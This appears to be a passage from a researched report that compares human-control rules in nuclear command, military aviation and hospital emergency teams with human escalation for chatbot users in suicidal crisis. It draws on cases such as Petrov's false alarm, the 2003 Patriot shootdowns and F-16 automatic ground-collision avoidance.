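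Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not yet have seen a missile that had just left the United States. He also said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

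Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. His report would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leadership, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported a real attack. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war, but he did keep a false warning from going up the chain of command, where each successive person would have had less time to assess it.

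In both American cases, people caught the error by checking a source of information that the fault had not affected. In 1980, the displays depended on a damaged message, but the satellites and radars behind them were working. Software could make the same comparison, since a rule that satellites and radars must agree is easy to automate. People also had an idea of what a real attack would look like, which gave them a reason to doubt the machine when the data did not fit. That judgment is harder to program, and Petrov relied on it almost entirely. The Soviet computer could assess the strength of a signal, but not whether anyone would have a reason to start a war with five missiles.

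Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong. A country might begin an attack with a few missiles aimed at the enemy's leaders, and an officer who reasoned the same way would dismiss it. Human judgement also has a mixed record, since a person's mistake probably caused the 1979 alarm. All three examples are false alarms that people caught, so they show that human checks can work but not how often they do.

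A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 lesser alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. No such alarm has ever been real, so operators have good reason to doubt any single warning. But the same experience could make them slow to believe a true one.

### What governments have promised about AI

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that the Pentagon is replacing much of its nuclear command and communications network, which by some estimates has 250 separate systems. The new equipment could use AI for many tasks short of the launch decision, such as sorting satellite data or drafting options for the president. Official promises of human control differ in how many of these tasks they cover.

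The broadest American promise of human control is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to people who interpret warnings. If a president saw only an AI system's summary, a human would still make the decision, but no one would check the sensors as officers did in 1979. The review is executive policy, so a later administration can replace it.

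Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it is not a treaty, contains no means of checking compliance and does not mention warning systems.

A month later, Congress put a third version into the defence act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military executes a president's decision. A positive action is something a person has to do before the next step can happen, so watching without objecting is not enough. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes this as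 the policy that Biden and Xi agreed, but their Lima statement concerns the decision itself, whereas the act concerns what happens after it.

Section 1638 is law, but it has little binding force because it is a statement of policy, worded with "should", and sets no penalty or procedure. Congress also used the section to welcome AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks, provided the military takes particular care.

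In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that, if enacted unchanged, would bind the Pentagon to a firmer rule. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

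On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Its concerns included false or misleading AI outputs, people's tendency to trust automation too much, and less time to make decisions.

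Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. This one passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) says that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against.

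A country could vote against the resolution and still support human control of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have a stated policy of keeping humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which the resolution quotes. The United States seems to object to international rules as such. Its delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI and warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

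The division continued into 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine of those countries boycotted the conference.

No nuclear-armed government openly argues that a machine should decide to launch. Governments have not settled how early in the process leading to that decision humans must be involved, and they can withdraw the only promises they have made about it.

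### Taking people off nuclear duty

Human control is of little use if the humans are unfit to exercise it. Since the 1960s the United States has used the Personnel Reliability Program to screen people who work with nuclear weapons. The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022.

Each unit has a certifying official, usually its commander, who decides whether a person may do nuclear work. The official interviews the candidate and reviews their security investigation, personnel file and health records, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Everyone takes drug tests, and people in some command posts may face random polygraph examinations. President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* quotes requirements that staff be dependable, mentally alert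 and technically proficient, and that they be evaluated for as long as they hold the post.

The programme picks up psychiatric signs through that continuing evaluation. Suppose Dana, a missile officer, has begun to sleep badly and tells a colleague that she sometimes wishes she were dead.

- **Who reports.** Dana has a duty to report anything that might affect her own reliability. Her colleague and her supervisor have the same duty towards her, and medical staff who treat her must tell the certifying official about any condition that could matter.
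- **Who decides.** The certifying official can suspend her from nuclear duty at once, before anyone has made a diagnosis. A doctor or psychologist then examines her and gives a recommendation, but the decision remains with the official.
- **How she returns.** If the official is satisfied that she is reliable again, the suspension ends and she goes back to work. If not, the official decertifies her, which is a more lasting removal. She can return after that only if the cause no longer exists and a more senior officer approves.

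The services have adjusted the details. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016), for example, abolished temporary decertification, an intermediate status, and changed the timeline for suspensions.

Removal has been fairly common. Lachlan Forrow and colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998 that the military took about 66,000 people off nuclear duty between 1975 and 1990, some 20% of them for psychiatric problems. That is roughly 800 psychiatric removals a year. These figures show that commanders used their power to remove people, but not how many of those people would have done anything dangerous. Under the programme, the certifying official doesn't have to predict that, only to judge whether a person is reliable enough for the work now, and when in doubt can give the post to somebody else.

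This caution hardly affects the mission, but it can do the individual considerable harm. An officer who expects to lose her post has a reason to say nothing to a doctor, and colleagues may hesitate to report a friend. After a scandal over cheating in missile officers' examinations, the Pentagon ordered reviews in 2014. These criticised the programme as burdensome and too concerned with paperwork, and the department gave commanders more discretion. The U.S. Air Force's version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, states the aim of helping certifying officials decide more efficiently, and tells commanders to seek help if the rules prevent them from taking care of their staff.

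The programme covers the crews but not the president, whose order they carry out. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, saying that a launch officer did not need to know this.

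## Human control and pilot safety in military aviation

Military aviation has no single rule like the one in American nuclear command, where a launch requires several deliberate human acts. A person approves each strike from a Reaper drone, some air defences can fire by themselves, and one system on the F-16 fighter takes control from the pilot.

### What the American rule on autonomous weapons requires

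The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The rewritten version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and controls that show operators clearly which actions are theirs and which the system will perform.

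The standard doesn't require a human in the loop for each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it doesn't require constant control either, and that it has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let the weapon find and attack targets by itself.

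The Pentagon's categories correspond roughly to the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop":

| Pentagon category | What the operator does | Nearest common term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then attacks | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches a weapon that selects its own targets, and can stop it | Human on the loop |
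| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon and has no further part | Neither |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Just Security gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

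Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development, and they or their counterparts must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks too large or too fast for people to handle shot by shot. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three that have long been able to engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot: the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, and the Army's Patriot missile system.

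The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September. No revision appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still current. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition fits supervision better than approval of every shot, so the new version won't necessarily be stricter.

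Officials and critics have both described the present rule inaccurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon memo on AI in January had "apparently removed" the human judgement requirement. The memo may have shown that the Pentagon's leaders cared more about speed, but the directive still contained the requirement, and the official was citing the directive as current policy five months later.

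Congress could make the standard harder to withdraw. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence act, which covers nuclear launch decisions, would also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't explain what that judgement would look like. The draft would, however, require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would give outsiders some evidence of how the standard works in practice.

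### Who approves a shot from an uncrewed aircraft

A remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper has a crew, although the crew sits in a ground station. A strike normally goes as follows:

1. The pilot and a sensor operator find and follow a target with the aircraft's cameras.
2. Someone with authority over the strike clears it under the rules of engagement. When troops on the ground need support, this is usually a specially trained controller who is with them or watching the video. For a planned strike it is a more senior commander.
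3. The pilot fires. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target until impact.

Either crew member can call off the attack if something looks wrong, such as a civilian walking into view. In the last seconds, the sensor operator can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away. This human control comes from crew procedures and the rules of engagement. It is much tighter than Directive 3000.09 requires, and the directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by laser.

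The US Air Force is also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Software will fly them, and a human, often the pilot of a nearby fighter, will assign their tasks. Frank Kendall, then the air force secretary, said in 2024 that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft used weapons. Oversight could mean approving each shot or only being able to stop one.

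Whether a drone's operator decides to attack or only supervises can be a matter of policy more than engineering. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", who supervises a mission the drone can carry out alone. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still decides whether to attack. The military could relax that practice without building a new aircraft.

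The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a planning memo that covers a commander, career fields and powers to buy equipment but doesn't settle who will approve a shot.

### The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft

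Patriot batteries defend troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they shot down two allied aircraft.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the American crew assumed it was an Iraqi missile and fired. Both men aboard the Tornado died.

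The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004. Several things had gone wrong together:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered such missiles worldwide instead of the threats that Iraq was likely to have.
- The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The aircraft's own equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed.
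- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their screen with the wider picture of the air war.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

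On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that a headquarters ordered crews to ready their launchers, and that the battery, which was in automatic mode, then fired although nobody had intended it to.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was built to meet, but in Iraq its crews had only nine ballistic missile engagements, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing in front of the radars, even a tiny error rate could produce a fatal mistake. The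 task force recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley, attributes the accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. In the Tornado case, a person had to authorise the shot, but that approval added little protection because the crew had almost nothing to check the software's classification against. They had also learned to trust the software and believed they would be hit if they hesitated. The officers who caught NORAD's false alarms, by contrast, had satellites and radars to consult.

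### An aircraft that takes control from its pilot

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system transfers control in the other direction, from the pilot to the aircraft. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and leave the pilot unconscious for many seconds. Pilots can also lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target and fail to notice the ground. Older equipment warned the pilot with a light or a voice, which cannot help someone who is unconscious.

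The newer system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, works in a continuous cycle:

1. It combines the aircraft's position, speed and direction with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery now.
3. If that path still clears the ground by a safe margin, the system does nothing.
4. When almost no margin is left, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard.
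5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

The system's engineers worked to three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a sudden pull-up at the wrong moment could injure the pilot or cause a crash. The system therefore doesn't act if its data may be unreliable. Fighter pilots also often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and if the system interrupted them, they would switch it off and lose its protection.

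The system guards against nuisance activations mainly by triggering late. Test pilots flew aggressive manoeuvres close to the ground to find the point by which an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and engineers set the system to act only after that point. Markers on the pilot's display move together as the automatic recovery approaches. A pilot who is awake and has a reason to continue can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

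In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive. His instructor radioed him to recover and got no response. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. In published counts, the US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving at least a dozen F-16 pilots, and the total is probably higher by now.

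The system acts the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. It needs no diagnosis because it measures only the aircraft's path and the distance to the ground. Both are known precisely, and when a crash is a second or two away there is hardly any doubt about what to do.

### Why sudden handover often goes badly

A person who takes over from a machine needs to know what is happening before they can act well. If they have only been watching, or have stopped watching, they have to work this out while the situation keeps changing. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had relied on a fully automated decision aid understood the situation less well than people who had been making the decisions themselves, and were slower to decide when the aid failed. They called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

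In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a driving-simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues measured how long drivers took to steady their steering after taking over from an automated car. The car returned control either at a regular interval or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds in both conditions, but when the handover was predictable they looked at the road more consistently and, after about 10 seconds, steered more stably. The participants were ordinary drivers, not military aircrew, but they needed this long for a simple and familiar task, so a person taking over a complicated case might need far longer.

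This suggests that designers should warn people before a handover and keep them informed in the meantime. They can also make the situation safe before handing over control. The F-16 system returns control only when the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground, so a groggy pilot does not have to perform the recovery. Similarly, under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its operator intended must either obtain further instructions or end the attack, which does not require an operator who is ready to take over.

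### Grounding aircrew and getting them back

Each American military flying unit has access to a flight surgeon, a doctor trained in aviation medicine who often flies with the crews. Aircrew must tell the flight surgeon about illness, medicines and any treatment they get elsewhere, including mental health care. They are also expected to stop flying if they feel unfit.

A flight surgeon who sees signs of depression, psychosis or suicidal thoughts can have a pilot grounded immediately. Formally, the flight surgeon usually makes a recommendation to the commander, who seldom has a reason to overrule it. As in the Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear staff, doubt about whether the person is currently fit for duty is enough to justify removal.

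How a pilot returns to flying depends on the problem. A pilot who was sleeping badly after a bereavement may return within days or weeks, once the flight surgeon is satisfied. A pilot with a diagnosed disorder usually needs treatment, a period of stability and a waiver, which is formal permission to fly despite a normally disqualifying condition. Specialists may examine the pilot before a senior medical authority decides. Some conditions, such as a lasting psychotic disorder, generally end a flying career.

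Pilots therefore have a strong reason to hide symptoms, as therapy clients do when they fear being hospitalized. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots, mainly civilians, in *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022). Of these pilots, 56% said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. In a smaller survey of US military pilots, Hoffman and colleagues found that roughly seven in ten had avoided care because they feared losing their flying status.

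Both samples consisted of volunteers, who may have had more complaints about the system than other pilots. The questions also covered physical health, so the figures don't show how many pilots hide suicidal thoughts. An anonymous survey of civilian airline pilots comes closer to showing this. Alexander Wu and colleagues reported in *Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (2016) that 12.6% of about 1,850 respondents met the threshold for likely depression and 4.1% had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Some of them were presumably flying passengers without having told a doctor.

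Authorities with the power to ground an unfit pilot can't use it if his illness is concealed from them. In March 2015 a co-pilot at the airline Germanwings killed himself and 149 other people. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier, and that other doctors had judged him unfit for work. Neither he nor the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. The investigators pointed to his fear of losing his right to fly and his income, and to doctors' uncertainty about when they could break confidentiality. They asked for clearer rules on disclosure and more support for pilots who lose their licence, since a stricter duty to report could lead pilots to avoid doctors altogether.

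Reforms since then have mostly tried to make it easier for pilots to be honest about their mental health. In civilian aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing pilots to fly on certain antidepressants in 2010 and has since added others to the list. In 2024, an expert committee gave the FAA 24 recommendations, including a way to disclose past treatment without punishment, looser rules on reporting talking therapy, and more support from fellow pilots. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2025 that would require the agency to act on them.

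The Brandon Act, which the Pentagon began to implement in 2023, lets service members ask a supervisor for a mental health evaluation at any time without giving a reason. However, a pilot who asks for one may still be grounded.

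## How far the comparison with critical fields holds

The rules for nuclear and air forces suggest an argument for escalation:

1. Where a mistake could be grave and irreversible, other fields keep a trained human in the decision.
2. A suicidal user's conversation with a chatbot is such a case.
3. So the chatbot service must bring in a trained human.

Writers on chatbots have mostly taken their precedents from fields other than nuclear command and military aviation. Ethan Rhee, in Columbia Political Review, cites doctors, therapists, teachers and content moderators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once compared AI with aircraft, but he was talking about tests before release, not about a person joining a conversation. CrisisTalk, a publication on crisis care, quotes him in November 2024 suggesting that companies certify a model as safe, as they would "a new drug or a new airplane".

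The first premise is true of American nuclear launches, but not of critical fields in general. The Navy's Phalanx gun can fire without a person approving each shot, and the F-16's collision-avoidance system takes control from the pilot. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that mandatory human control "has never been standard practice" in commercial or military use of machines. That claim is too broad if it includes nuclear weapons, but armed forces seem to decide case by case whether to require human control, and sometimes conclude that the machine is safer alone.

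The second premise is right about the stakes but less clear about which decision the human is supposed to be in. Before a nuclear launch, a human can refuse to let an irreversible act happen. In a suicidal crisis, the irreversible act would be the user's own, and the chatbot doesn't decide whether it takes place. The conclusion follows only if being "in the decision" means the same thing in both situations.

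### Approving, supervising and helping

A human can have three different jobs in an automated system. An approver must agree before the machine can complete an act, as a Reaper pilot must before the aircraft fires a missile. A supervisor watches a machine act by itself and can stop it, as the crew of an automatic air defence battery should. A helper comes to a person in trouble and does something the machine cannot.

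Nuclear and weapons rules restrain the use of force by requiring people to approve or supervise it. They do not require anyone to help a person in danger. Escalation mostly requires a helper, such as the counsellor who joins in a warm handoff or the sister who checks on Marek. The American Medical Association is asking for helpers when it says chatbots should provide immediate referrals and "clear pathways to human care". Grando and Solomonides put both escalation pathways and monitoring under the heading "Humans in the Loop for AI Chatbots", although these are quite different jobs.

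Designers who confuse the jobs can build the wrong system. Two launch officers must both turn their keys because an unauthorised launch would be catastrophic. As an invented example, suppose software spots 80% of people in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while a human observer, judging independently, spots 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

| Who can trigger the step | People in danger reached | Others wrongly reached |
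|---|---|---|
| Software and human must agree | 48% | 0.05% |
| Either is enough | 92% | About 6% |

Requiring agreement, as the two-person rule does, makes sense before a police visit, where a mistake does serious harm. It makes little sense before an offer of help that the user can decline, because it would leave more than half the people in danger without the offer.

### Where the cases differ

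The table compares escalation with three cases from nuclear command and military aviation. Its last column covers removing nuclear staff or pilots from duty because of psychiatric signs.

| | Chatbot user in crisis | Nuclear launch | Drone strike | Removal from duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main human job | Helper | Approver | Approver | Assessor, who may also arrange help |
| How often | Possibly millions of flags a week | No real attack so far | Each strike | About 800 psychiatric removals a year from US nuclear duty, 1975–1990 |
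| Time available | Unknown; minutes to weeks | Under 10 minutes for the president | Varies | Immediate suspension, then time to assess |
| If nobody acts | The user stays in danger | No launch | The target survives, and troops may be at risk | An unfit person stays on duty |
| Who is in danger | The user | Whole populations | People on the ground | The staff member and others |
| Agreed to be watched? | Seldom beyond terms of service | Crews, yes | Crew, yes; target, no | Yes, as a condition of the job |

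The more often cases arise, the less care each one can get. The 147 lesser missile alarms that Senators Hart and Goldwater counted came about twice a week, so officers could confer over each one. Even a detector with 99.9% specificity would flag 2.8 million ChatGPT users a week. A company could give each of them a few minutes of one person's attention, or give a much smaller group something closer to a proper assessment.

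The time available partly supports escalating to a human. The F-16 system acts when a second or two is left, too late for anyone else to help. A suicidal crisis may last for hours, and a person with recurring thoughts may have weeks, which gives someone time to ask questions. But a launch officer can calculate when a missile would land, while a reviewer does not know when a user might act, so an hour's wait in a queue could be harmless or fatal.

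The most important difference is that holding back when in doubt is safer in nuclear command than in a suicidal crisis. If officers doubt a missile warning and wait, nothing is launched, and submarines could still retaliate later. Requiring another person's approval therefore favours the safer outcome, at least if the warning may be false. Air defence is less clear, because a Patriot crew that holds its fire may let a real missile through. In a suicidal crisis, waiting leaves the user in danger, but a clumsy response can also do harm. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* predicts that companies afraid of lawsuits will push 988 even on people who never mentioned suicide, which could deepen distress and discourage disclosure. Since neither acting nor waiting is reliably safe, the nuclear practice of holding back offers little guidance.

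The comparison also depends on whose safety the rule protects. A commander who suspends a missile officer is mainly protecting other people from her mistakes, but a company that suspends a suicidal user's account protects nobody. The F-16 pilot is a better match for the user because he is both the operator and the person in danger. But a pilot who has fainted almost certainly wants the aircraft to recover, while a suicidal user may be torn about getting help or may have already refused it.

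Finally, nuclear staff and pilots accept scrutiny in return for a job, and they know in advance what can disqualify them. Even so, many pilots avoid doctors or hide symptoms. Chatbot users have agreed only to terms of service, so they have less reason to cooperate, and they can switch to another chatbot within a minute.

### What carries over

The approver's job carries over wherever the service itself might do something hard to undo, such as telling Lena's father about her suicidal thoughts or sending police to Marek's flat. A person who checks the case first has a role like that of Petrov, who kept a doubtful warning from going further up the chain. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a similar check for users who plan to harm others.

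The value of such a check depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who reads the same text as the classifier is more like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado than like NORAD's officers, who could consult independent sensors. Even so, a human may be better than the classifier at recognising a joke or a film script. A second source of information would help more than a second reading of the same text. In Marek's case, a trained person could learn a good deal by asking whether he has slept and whether he feels safe tonight.

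The rules for removing staff from duty are also useful because they combine the duty to report psychiatric signs with trained assessors, a set procedure and a way back to work. A chatbot company that took on a duty to act would likewise need reviewers trained in psychosis and mania as well as suicide, written rules on which signs lead to which step, and a way back for users. A way back might mean that the company deletes a mistaken flag and the reviewer's note, tells the user when any extra monitoring ends, and restores any features it had restricted. Without these, the company would be copying only the duty to report, which makes pilots hide their symptoms.

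### Whether a human check works

Human review is worth having only if the reviewer's judgement improves the result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that it usually does. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others stress that officials must be free to overrule the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. None of the strictest policies defined what counts as meaningful.

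Green found that most of the evidence goes against all three approaches. People tend to defer to software even when other information contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they really were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. However, one study of child welfare screening in Pennsylvania found that staff caught many of the software's errors.

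His second criticism is that a promise of human oversight can make faulty software look acceptable. A chatbot company could reassure legislators by pointing to its trained reviewers, even if the chatbot still answered people in crisis badly and only a fraction of them reached a reviewer. Green wants agencies to show beforehand that it is appropriate to use the algorithm in the decision and that people can actually oversee it. The public should then have a chance to examine the plan and reject it.

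Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. His criticism therefore applies to the reviewer who decides whether a flag is right, and much less to a counsellor who talks to the user. He also thinks humans alone should make decisions that require a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. That is sensible advice for deciding what to do about a person in crisis, but it doesn't help identify who might be in crisis, because nobody could read a billion people's conversations without software to choose which ones to read.

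Some of the research Green cites suggests that people work better with an algorithm if they have to form a preliminary judgement before they see its suggestion. To improve review, a company could hide the risk score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. It could also mix in conversations that the software did not flag, so that reviewers can't assume there is something to find.

Even a careful reviewer may take the blame for other people's choices. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that here the person takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the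 reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also put off repairs to a part that kept clogging. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error.

Something similar could happen to a contractor who has five minutes for each flag, sees a short extract and clears a user who later dies. The company would have chosen the extract, the time limit and the threshold. A relative who receives an alert could be in the same position with even less information. OpenAI says trusted contacts are not responsible, but a grieving friend may still feel responsible. Investigators who followed Elish would start by asking who set the limits.

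### Who has to prove what

Defenders of human involvement can reply that an imperfect check may still be better than none. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* includes a debate over whether a human must always be in the loop, mainly for AI that provides therapy, where the human would be a clinician responsible for the treatment. According to the report's introduction to the question, oversight might be much less necessary if people treat the chatbot as a friend, though safety concerns would remain. Many people use general-purpose chatbots for both therapy and friendship.

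Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, thinks AI always needs human oversight. He argues that nobody has shown AI can evaluate its own workings without bias, so people outside the system have to assess its results. This is a strong reason for independent audits, but it doesn't show that someone should read each conversation. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, thinks no generative AI is ready yet to treat mental illness without human oversight, though he accepts that the cost of oversight is its main drawback. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would decide task by task. A chatbot might book appointments or explain sleep hygiene on its own, while a definitive diagnosis would need considerable human oversight.

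Hank Greely, a law professor, would require a human until solid evidence shows that AI alone does at least as well for a given kind of patient, and he puts the burden of proof on those who promote the AI. The psychologist Robert Levenson warns against judging from shocking cases alone. Some users of mental health chatbots will die by suicide after the software misses the signs, but so will some patients of human therapists, and he wants to compare the rates. He also asks whether therapists should use a bot themselves, for example to review recordings of sessions for signs of suicide risk. Such a review might catch signs that a tired therapist overlooks, but it would not have revealed what Sophie Rottenberg kept from her therapist.

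Greely would keep the human until someone proves that the machine can manage without one, whereas Green would not let anyone rely on human oversight until someone proves that it works. Nobody has proved either for general-purpose chatbots, which more than a billion people already use. The practical answer is to compare versions of the service directly, for instance in a randomised trial of giving users a phone number versus a warm handoff.

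### A closer comparison: hospital rapid response teams

Hospitals have run a similar comparison with physical illness. Nurses on a general ward measure a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and alertness. If the readings cross a set threshold, the nurses call a team trained in emergency or intensive care to the bedside. This is a much better model for escalation than a launch order, because the human is there to help, the patient is the person in danger, and the situation arises every day.

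The first large randomised test was the MERIT trial, which the MERIT study investigators (2005) reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team (12) or carry on as usual (11). Staff in the first group spent four months learning when to call the team, with lectures, videos, posters and a list of criteria attached to their ID badges. The investigators then compared the two groups over six months.

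| Events per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | With a team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrest, unexpected death or unplanned intensive care | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams proves more difficult than anticipated*, think the most likely reason is that the trial was too small. Bad outcomes were rarer, and varied more between hospitals, than the investigators had expected, so detecting the 30% reduction they were looking for would have taken more than 100 hospitals. Chrysochoou and Gunn also had faith in the idea because their own hospital had used such a team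 for more than five years.

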